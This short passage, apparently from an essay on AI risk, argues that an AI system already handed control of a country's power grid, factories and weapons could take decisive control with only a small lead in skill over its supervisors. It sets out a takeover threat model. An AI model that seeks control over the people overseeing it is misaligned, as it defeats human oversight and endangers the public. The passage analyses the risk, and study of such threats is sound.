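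A faster learner could gain a decisive advantage more easily if people handed it power in advance. A system that already runs a country's power grid, factories and weapons doesn't have to use its skill to gain control of them, so it might need only a small lead in skill over the people who are supposed to supervise it.
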